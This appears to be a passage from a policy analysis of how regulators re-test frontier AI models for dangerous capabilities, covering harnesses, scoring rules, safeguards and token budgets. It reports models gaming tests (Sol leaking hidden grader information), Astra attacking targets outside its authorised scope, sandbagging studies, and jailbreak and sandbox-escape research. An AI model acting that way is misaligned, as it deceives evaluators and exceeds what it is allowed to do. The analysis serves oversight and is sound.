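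In a dispute over a re-test, an evaluator's access to information matters as much as its access to the model. An evaluator at AL1 may learn only that the developer's results did not conflict with the evaluator's. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance. To do a matched run, an evaluator must know the developer's actual settings, which requires at least the description available at AL2.

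### Which side the access favours

A regulator with only a public API may find less than the developer could. If the evaluator in the example had used one and solved 8 tasks, the result would do little to confirm the developer's 20%, because filters and refusals could account for many of the failures. An evaluator with little time may also find less. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release, and Charnock and colleagues think that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests. A low score from such a short re-test is therefore weak evidence that the developer tested adequately.

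A regulator with a model's weights may find more than any API customer could, for example by fine-tuning the model. The developer had the same access, but it can object that the method is irrelevant to the risk it had to assess. Whether that objection works depends on who else could use the method. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, as Microsoft's Azure service did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only the developer's staff or someone who stole the weights could fine-tune other closed models, so the regulator's score for such a model counts against the developer only if its risk assessment should have covered theft or misuse by staff.

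An evaluator can avoid much of this argument by reporting a separate score for each level of access. Suppose the evaluator had also fine-tuned the model, raising the total from 27 tasks to 33. If customers cannot fine-tune the model, the 6 extra tasks are some evidence of how dangerous the model would be if stolen, but very little evidence of how dangerous the product is.

### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

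ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ. The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction to keep track of earlier work in long conversations.

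The two published scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, the 62.7% from the highest and the 99.9% from a lower one. ARC Prize's full results allow a comparison at equal effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
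| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The gap is more than twice as large at low effort as at the highest. ARC Prize normally relies on a single run rather than an average, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores mean little. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every level of effort, at about $17,000 instead of $26,000 for the highest. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the combinations of game and effort that it solved with both harnesses. The higher score took less computation, which counts against the view that a higher score shows only more effort.

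OpenAI had described the mechanism two months earlier, when its older model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the harness, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

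Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. A regulator that compared its own score from a newer harness with a developer's old score would make the same mistake.

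ARC Prize keeps both harnesses so that it can compare models under identical conditions and also measure how well each performs with the tools its maker intended. For a dangerous capability test under the Code, the second measurement usually matters more, because the developer has to match the scaffolds that customers are likely to use. OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. If a developer sold a model with such features but tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks without them, it would find a low score hard to defend. A regulator that used a generic harness would also risk failing to elicit the model's full capabilities.

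### How much scaffolds usually matter

Most comparisons find smaller effects than this. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran the same models in different coding scaffolds and found differences of 0 to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Only the largest difference was clearly more than chance, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds, also found that the choice of scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

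*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares changing the harness with running the same harness again. On a set of hard tasks, either one changed a median of 13% of task outcomes. Some harnesses suited some models better, but a harness that helped one model could hold back another. On this evidence, a developer that attributes a large gap between its results and a regulator's to "a different scaffold" needs to explain what the scaffold did.

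Changing the scaffold can have larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. It also cites a leaderboard on which one model's score differed by nearly 48 points between scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points. That test used just 15 tasks with one attempt each, so chance alone could account for about half of the difference.

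The type of task may explain part of the disagreement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how far different scaffolds agree on which models are best, and found a reliability of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on a web-browsing one, though the lower figure is very uncertain. Faulty connections between scaffold and benchmark may explain more of it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one. Two competent scaffolds for the same task often seem to give similar scores, but a model can lose most of its score when the scaffold lacks something the model needs, such as memory or a working connection.

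An evaluator can measure the scaffold's contribution by changing one setting at a time. In the example, it could test the model with both scaffolds and both token budgets, keep the developer's other settings, and average several runs.

| Tasks solved, of 50 | Developer's scaffold | Newer scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 12 | 14 |
| 50 million tokens | 15 | 24 |

The larger budget adds 3 tasks with the developer's scaffold and 10 with the newer one. If the newer scaffold did not exist when the developer ran its test, a larger budget would have added only 3 tasks to the developer's result. The other 7 come from combining the larger budget with the newer scaffold. An evaluator that tested only the first and last of these four conditions could not separate those 7 from the 3.

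### How METR's scoring rule changed a time horizon

Two testers can score identical transcripts very differently. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, here the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR had access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning text. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

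METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

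| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR thinks that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the scaffold may also change the scoring problem.

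In tests for a dangerous capability, the right scoring rule depends on what the model did. If it found the secret string in a file that the tester had accidentally left behind, counting that as a success would exaggerate its skill, because it did not show that it could exploit the flaw. If it broke into the computer that grades the test, it failed the task as set but showed that it could attack real systems, which may be more worrying. An evaluator should report such attempts separately, because a single total would hide these differences.

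In the example, suppose the model got 8 of its 27 solutions from leftover files. Without them, the score falls from 54% to 38%, just below the 40% threshold. The same rule has to apply to the developer's test. If 3 of its 10 solutions came from such files, its score falls to 14%, and the gap shrinks from 34 points to 24.

The evaluator also counted a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. If 85 of its 250 attempts succeeded, the average success rate was 34%, also below the threshold. Both figures are valid, but they apply to different attackers. The any-of-five figure applies to an attacker who can retry without getting caught and so needs only one success, and the average applies to one who would set off an alarm after the first failure. If a developer's policy sets a threshold of 40% without saying which figure it means, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

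Testers can correct a difference in scoring rules more easily than a difference in access or scaffold. As long as the regulator and the developer have kept their transcripts, each can score them under both rules without running the model again.

### Settings that both sides must record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that test logs may be impossible to interpret or reproduce unless testers also record the model version, provider, software version and settings. The list below adds points from the cases above.

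| Setting | What to record | What a missing entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, host and numerical precision | Whether both sides tested the same model |
| Access | API, token probabilities, fine-tuning or weights | Whether customers or attackers could do the same |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and any attempt to get around them | Whether failures were refusals |
| Scaffold | Software version, tools, internet access, and how it keeps reasoning and shortens the history | Whether the model lost track of its own work |
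| Prompts | Full text of the standing instructions and task prompts | Whether the wording discouraged the model or encouraged cheating |
| Effort | Reasoning effort, temperature, token and time limits | How hard the model was able to try |
| Tasks | Version of the task set, and any tasks left out | Whether one side had an easier test |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how the tester combined them | Whether the score is an average or a best result |
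| Scoring | Grader and its version, and the treatment of cheating and broken runs | Whether the same transcript would get the same mark |
| Other runs | Every trial run, its purpose and its result, including settings the tester rejected | Whether the tester picked a convenient run |
| Logs | All inputs, outputs and tool responses, and the grader's own logs | Almost everything else |

Some of these entries look trivial but can affect the result. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds used a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 attempts, the model rebuilt part of the software for the scaffold's copy and the grader then crashed with its own, a failure that someone with only the scores would have blamed on the model.

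ARC Prize's testing policy shows that keeping such records is practical. For each model, ARC Prize publishes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits. It labels every ARC-AGI-3 result with the harness used, declares any tools and provides a replay of each game. A developer could not publish replays of successful cyberattacks so freely but could give them to the AI Office.

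Published records are usually much less complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outsider had reported on the same thing, the outsiders had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Developers may well keep better records than they publish, so these figures describe what an outside evaluator starts with before the Commission sends a request for information.

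### If the developer's records are incomplete

If a developer's test record omits a setting, the evaluator can't match the original run exactly but can repeat the test at every plausible value of that setting. How much this helps depends on how widely the scores vary. If a developer had tested Astra with the Standard harness and not recorded the reasoning effort, the possible scores would range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so many different reported results would be believable. With the Provider Adapter, the scores would range only from 96.7% to 99.9%, so the omission would hardly matter.

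In the example, suppose the developer had not recorded its prompts. The evaluator could try the developer's usual prompts from that period, the scaffold's standard prompts and a few simple alternatives. If the model solved 22 to 26 tasks with every prompt, the reported 10 would look doubtful. If the number ranged from 9 to 25 depending on the prompt, the evaluator could not rule out that the developer had honestly measured 10, though it could ask why the developer had used a prompt that worked so badly.

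Missing records do not prove that the developer under-elicited its model, since a developer with careless bookkeeping may have tested well. But the AI Act requires developers to document their adversarial testing, and signatories of the Code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations. The gap can therefore itself be a breach, which the Commission can prove from the file without running the model. Treating this breach as a minor formality would give a developer with a poor test a reason to lose the settings rather than hand them over.

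A developer that withholds the records is in a worse position than one that never made them, because an incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information can itself lead to a fine. The developer also cannot safely save its best logs for later. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, anything it submits in reply to preliminary findings must be complete and not misleading. The Commission may set a deadline as short as 21 days and ignore anything that arrives afterwards, which leaves little time to reconstruct the settings of a test from two years earlier.

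The evaluator needs equally good records. If it cannot say which scaffold produced the 27 solved tasks, or how many of them came from leftover files, the developer can cite that uncertainty in its defence. The evaluator also has less excuse for gaps, because it knew when it ran the test that someone might dispute the result.

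## Bypassed safeguards and hidden capability

A high score in a re-test can have three explanations. The model may have had the ability all along, and its safeguards failed to keep people from using it. It may have had the ability but not fully shown it in the developer's tests. Or the ability may have appeared only after the evaluator did more elicitation or trained the model further. The total score doesn't show which explanation is correct, and each raises a different question about what, if anything, the developer did wrong.

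### Separate duties for capability and safeguards

If a developer missed a capability, Appendix 3.2 of the Code of Practice, on elicitation, applies. In the European Commission's text, Appendix 3.3 requires developers to evaluate how well their safeguards work, including under "adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking (getting past the safeguards with specially designed inputs) and fine-tuning attacks (training the safeguards away). Developers must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, how far people have got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

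The more a developer relies on safeguards to justify accepting a risk, the more thoroughly it has to test them. A developer that accepts the risk because its model cannot carry out cyberattacks relies on safeguards very little. But if a developer reports that its model is highly capable and accepts the risk because filters block attacks, it relies on those filters almost completely and has to test them rigorously.

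The developer in the example measured both capability and protection poorly, because refusals may have lowered its 20% score and nobody tried to get past the safeguards. The low score also gave the developer little reason to test the safeguards further. If the safeguards later failed, the AI Office could allege a breach of both duties, but the failure to protect would largely follow from the failure to measure capability.

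A different developer might report the capability correctly but overrate its safeguards. Suppose it reported that the unguarded version solved 26 of the 50 tasks, and that testers who tried to get past the released version's safeguards solved only 1. An evaluator then gets 27 with the unguarded version and 18 with the released one. The results for the unguarded version are close, so an accusation of poor elicitation would fail. The results for the released version are far apart, so the dispute would be about how the developer tested its safeguards.

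### What each combination of version and score suggests

A re-test score is easier to interpret once it is clear which version the evaluator tested.

| | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Released version | The safeguards may work, the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have tried too little. The result fits almost any report by the developer. | People can get the ability out of the product. If the developer relied on its safeguards, it overrated them. If it reported that the model lacked the ability, it was wrong about that. |
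| Unguarded version | The result supports a report of low capability, as far as the evaluator's effort allows. It provides no evidence about the safeguards. | The model has the ability. The result contradicts a report of low capability but agrees with a report of high capability. The safeguards remain untested. |

In the example, the high score of 54% on the version without safeguards counts against the developer because the developer had reported low capability. The same score would not count against a developer that had reported 52% and relied on its filters.

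A low score on the released version can be falsely reassuring if the evaluator didn't try to get past the safeguards. Running the 50 tasks with the safeguards on measures only what an ordinary customer gets. An attacker would try to bypass the safeguards, so the evaluator has to try too before it can conclude anything about them.

Testing both versions with the same tasks and settings distinguishes between the explanations. If the unguarded version solves 27 tasks and the released version solves 3 despite serious attempts to get past its safeguards, the safeguards are preventing the model from solving most of the tasks it otherwise could. If the released version solves 25, they are preventing very little.

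The model with safeguards is harder to separate from the model without them when the developer has published the weights. Users can then run the model without the developer's filters and fine-tune its refusals away, so test results for the unguarded model come close to describing what the public has.

Some tests also fall between the two versions because safeguards come in layers. OpenAI's account of its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra lists refusal training, classifiers (programs that detect harmful requests or answers), and the later detection and disruption of threats. An evaluator that switches off the classifiers may leave the refusal training in place, so its report should list the layers that were active.

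### How much a successful bypass proves

Bypassing a model's safeguards does not by itself show that the developer assessed them badly. AISI found in 2025 that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests, had risen from minutes to several hours. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces such jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

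Even good safeguards fail against skilled testers, so regulators need to compare the result with the developer's claim. Suppose a developer reported that a skilled team would need 40 hours to get past its filters. If an evaluator needed only 20 minutes and used a method that was public before the release, the developer's assessment was almost certainly poor. If the evaluator needed 35 hours, the result supports the developer's estimate, even though the safeguards failed.

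A developer has a better excuse if the method appeared after the release, but not a complete one, because Appendix 3.3 requires developers to consider how likely their safeguards are to become less effective. A developer that released a model in the summer of 2026 and assumed its filters would keep working indefinitely would have ignored AISI's February announcement.

How often a bypass works also matters. One that works once in 200 attempts is a serious problem if attackers can keep trying, but a much less serious one if the developer bans their accounts after the third attempt. Testers cannot measure that protection using accounts the developer has agreed not to ban.

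### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

Readers can easily mistake the results in AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra for results about the public product. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave the model difficult cyber tasks and observed whether it attacked targets outside the task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker puts malicious code into software that the real target uses. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

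AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off to see the full range of its behaviour. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they saw. The 29.2% figure therefore does not estimate how often Astra would do this for customers, or show that OpenAI's safeguards failed.

The test measured propensity, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked, rather than capability. Other language models simulated all the systems that Astra dealt with, so a completed attack shows what Astra attempted, not that its code would have worked on a real computer. How often Astra attacked outside targets depended heavily on the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had provoked these attacks most often, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, this fell to 4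 of 49.

The Code's duty of elicitation covers propensities as well as capabilities, so a result like this could show that a developer had missed a dangerous tendency. This result and OpenAI's system card can both be right, even though the card describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks from OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. OpenAI counted many kinds of misbehaviour across its own programming work, while AISI looked for one kind in hard cyber tests where earlier attempts had failed. The AISI result would disprove a claim that Astra always stays within its scope, but not a claim that it does so more often than Sol in everyday work.

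AISI published a more conventional capability test in early December. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, took control of the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The safeguards were off again. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

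Although OpenAI's reply is a good answer to the claim that every customer can now break into such a network, it doesn't rebut the finding that the model has the ability to do so. But that finding doesn't suggest that OpenAI had overlooked anything, because OpenAI has treated models as highly capable in cybersecurity since February.

Even as a measure of ability, the result could be too high or too low. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and that nobody was defending the network. AISI also noted that better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve the results, which it regards as a minimum.

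### Models that underperform on purpose

The second possible finding is that the model did worse in the developer's test than it could have, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, describes several ways this could happen. Someone could deliberately train a model to fail dangerous capability tests. Training could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it. A more advanced model might underperform to hide what it can do.

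The duty in Appendix 3.2 to guard against sandbagging applies whatever causes the sandbagging, but the cause matters for a fine. A developer that trained its model to fail acted intentionally, and one that suppressed an ability by accident may have been negligent. A developer whose model underperformed strategically is to blame only if the developer failed to use methods that would have prevented or exposed this.

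A matched run cannot expose sandbagging, because a model that underperformed at the developer's settings would probably do so again. The evaluator would also see it solve about 10 tasks, so the developer's score would look sound.

Researchers studying sandbagging need models whose hidden ability they can measure. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The password gives no help with the task, so a higher score with it shows that the model had the ability and was not using it.

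Taylor and colleagues used password-locked models in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, scoring at least 10 percentage points lower on some task without the password than with it. The other three were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging without knowing how the red team had trained them.

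In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly classifying all three benign models as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. It then classified two of the five correctly, which is still slightly worse than chance.

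Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on other tasks or against refusals did not work reliably.

A developer accused of missing a sandbagging model can partly defend itself with these results, since specialists who were looking for one failed to identify it. But a developer can train its model on a few demonstrations before the test without knowing whether the model is sandbagging, as Taylor and colleagues recommended in December 2025. A developer that tested a model in late 2026 using only prompts would have to explain why it skipped a step that takes so little effort.

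The step may not always work. A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms strategically. The contest used questions with clear answers, not long cyberattacks. Both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model. Ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate how often any method succeeds.

In a more recent theoretical paper, *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) gives a reason to expect that some sandbagging will always escape ordinary tests. A test shows only a model's replies. If a capable model gives exactly the replies that a weaker model would give, no test based on replies can tell the two apart. A weaker model cannot imitate a more capable one in the same way, because it cannot produce distinctions that it is unable to make. Passing a test can therefore prove that a model makes a certain distinction, but failing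 cannot prove that it is unable to.

Mahran's result depends on perfect imitation, and the theory does not cover whether a real model could work out every reply a weaker one would give. Still, the contest results are consistent with the theory, since sandbagging models were harder to detect when the red team had trained them to imitate an actual weaker model's outputs. The success of training on demonstrations is also consistent with it, because fine-tuning changes the weights, so on Mahran's account the evaluator is no longer testing the same model.

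Neither work shows that any released model has underperformed in this way. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch the models of the time if they did. But some of the conditions for such underperformance are present. Souly and colleagues found that Astra often reasoned about whether parts of its simulated environment were real, and a model that can recognise a test could in principle behave differently during one.

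### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

In the contest, training on demonstrations sometimes also raised the benign models' scores, so a gain from fine-tuning does not by itself prove a hidden ability.

One demonstration is very unlikely to teach a model to break into computer networks, so if a model solved 10 tasks before seeing a single example and 40 afterward, that would suggest it already had the ability. Training on 50,000 worked examples of attacks could well create the ability. Between these extremes, the evaluator needs controls to tell whether the training revealed the ability or created it.

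| Control | Likely result if the model already had the ability | Likely result if the training taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Give a model known to lack the ability the same training | That model improves little | That model improves about as much |
| Vary the number of demonstrations | Most of the gain comes with the first few | The gain keeps growing as the number rises |
| Use demonstrations in the right format but without useful solutions | The score may still rise | The score hardly rises |
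| Test saved versions from earlier in training | An earlier version may do the task without help | No earlier version can do it |
| Add random noise to the weights instead of training | The score may rise | The score stays the same or falls |

The last control works because noise contains no information about the task. If random changes to the weights improve a model's score, they probably disrupted whatever was lowering it. Mahran counts this among the published findings on sandbagging, but predicts that the improvement will be smaller on tasks that need more steps of internal processing. Noise may therefore reveal little about a model's ability to carry out a long cyberattack.

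Suppose fine-tuning raises the unguarded model's average over several runs from 27 tasks to 33. The evaluator gives the same training to an older model known to lack the skills being tested, and its average rises from 9 to 14. Training alone then seems to add about 5 tasks, so there is little sign of a hidden ability. If the older model had stayed at 9, a hidden ability would be more likely, but a weaker model may also learn less from the same examples. An early copy of the same model would be a better comparison if the developer kept one.

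As a control, the evaluator can train the model on one kind of task and test it on another. A gain on the second kind would be good evidence that the model already had the ability. If there is no gain, the ability may still be there, because a model can sandbag on some tasks and not others, and training on different tasks failed to unlock the models in the contest.

Some developers try to keep a dangerous ability out of a model by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this works well for protein models with published weights, but that the protection may not survive fine-tuning. A later tester who trains such a model on the missing material has probably taught it the ability, so the developer's report of low capability may have been correct. But the filtering was also a safeguard, and fine-tuning attacks are among the examples in Appendix 3.3.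 A developer that published the weights and relied on the filtering without testing it against fine-tuning could still be in breach.

The Code defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities and lists fine-tuning among the techniques, so elicitation is not limited to abilities that a model already has. If the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios had the resources for the same training, the developer should have considered the result even if the training taught the model something new. The developer's original score may then have been right, and its mistake would be failing to foresee what others could train the model to do.

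## How much testing effort the developer owed

A developer that tests the right version of its model with working tools still has to decide when to stop. The developer in the example allowed one attempt of 2.5 million tokens per task, and the evaluator allowed five attempts of 50 million. To judge whether the developer stopped too early, a regulator needs to know what more effort would have added, and how much of that the developer could have foreseen. An effort curve, a graph of a model's score against testing effort, helps with both.

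### Effort curves for 12 models

In June 2026, AISI researchers published effort curves from seven tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). On five of the tests, they ran six models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same scaffold throughout and allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. A compaction tool summarised older parts of the transcript once it grew past 130,000 tokens. The model being tested could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if a second model flagged the first as repeating itself.

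Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five of them it received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. For the remaining two tests, both in cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI results. Ten models had tried 71 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and five had tried The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million. The seven tests covered 12 models in all.

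To draw a curve, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used in each attempt when it first submitted a right answer. The height of the curve at 2.5 million tokens is the share of attempts that had succeeded by then, so one long run also gives the score for every smaller budget.

The table compares each test's usual budget in published evaluations with the study's limit. A model counts as still improving if its score was rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens when it reached the limit.

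| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
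| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Three of six |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gains on the first two tests varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains in programming started from budgets that were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%, so a developer that had stopped at 2.5 million tokens could not cite the 0.3 points as evidence that it had missed nothing.

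The cyber curves matter most for the example. All ten models were still improving on the 71 tasks at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, seemingly because it reached the limit of its ability early in the attack. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, also levelled off, probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

These results probably understate what the models can do, because McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and a single scaffold. The scoring may have been generous, though, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests.

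### The study with Irregular

AISI had already found large gains from bigger budgets in cyber tests, in a study with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Each ran some of its own private tasks, AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens and Irregular up to 1,000 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). On about 8% of AISI's tasks, no model succeeded until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

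Irregular's attempts cost under $1 on easier tasks and close to $100 on some of the hardest, while AISI's averaged about $10.

### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues also compared successive models task by task, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. On all six remaining tests, newer models could solve more of the tasks in at least two attempts. They also solved those tasks more consistently on every test except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six. Progress came mainly from solving harder tasks and solving them more often. A low cap hides much of that progress because hard tasks tend to need long attempts.

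AISI found a rough relationship between the tokens a model needs for a task and the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks. If the trend holds, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would stop a model before it finished most tasks that take a person several hours, however skilled the model is. No model that AISI tested completed the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

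A developer that reuses the token cap from its previous model's test may therefore underestimate each new model by more than it did the one before. For frontier models, AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. However, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

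### Evidence that the curves flatten

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups published results on four tests by the number of tokens used and averages the ten best scores in each group. For models from every half-year period, the scores level off or fall beyond a certain number of tokens. The analysis comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, and gives the author's view, not necessarily the institute's.

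This is good evidence against expecting unlimited gains from more tokens, but we can infer little from it about the developer's cap. Each point on these curves comes from a different model, so the curves may flatten only because the models that use the most tokens are not the best ones. When Ruiloba Portilla compared low, medium and high effort settings of the same two models, scores usually rose with effort. The four tests consist of questions, not cyberattacks, and the analysis excludes repeated attempts. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the number of tokens at which scores peak has generally grown over time, which agrees with AISI's findings.

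A plateau can also come from the test equipment. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested whether models can break out of the isolated environments in which they run code. With up to 100 million tokens, scores on the harder tasks levelled off, but the researchers call the plateau inconclusive because models had often crashed the test machine, usually early in the attempt, and could not continue. A regulator should check the transcripts behind a developer's flat curve for such crashes before accepting that more tokens would not have raised scores.

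### Repeated attempts

A tester can also put in more effort by running the same task again from the start. If a model solves a task with probability p in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance and twenty give 64%.

The formula applies to one task at a time. A model with an average score of 5% may have a 5% chance of solving each task, or it may always solve one task in twenty and never solve the others. In the second case, a thousand attempts at each task would still leave the score at 5%. A developer that made one attempt at each task cannot tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to repeat at least the tasks the model failed.

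Whether a misuser could benefit from repeated attempts depends first on recognising a success. In a cyberattack this is usually easy, because the attacker either gets into the system or does not. Someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may get one right answer among twenty and have no way to pick it out. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit more answers raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. They consider such feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, for example by running code.

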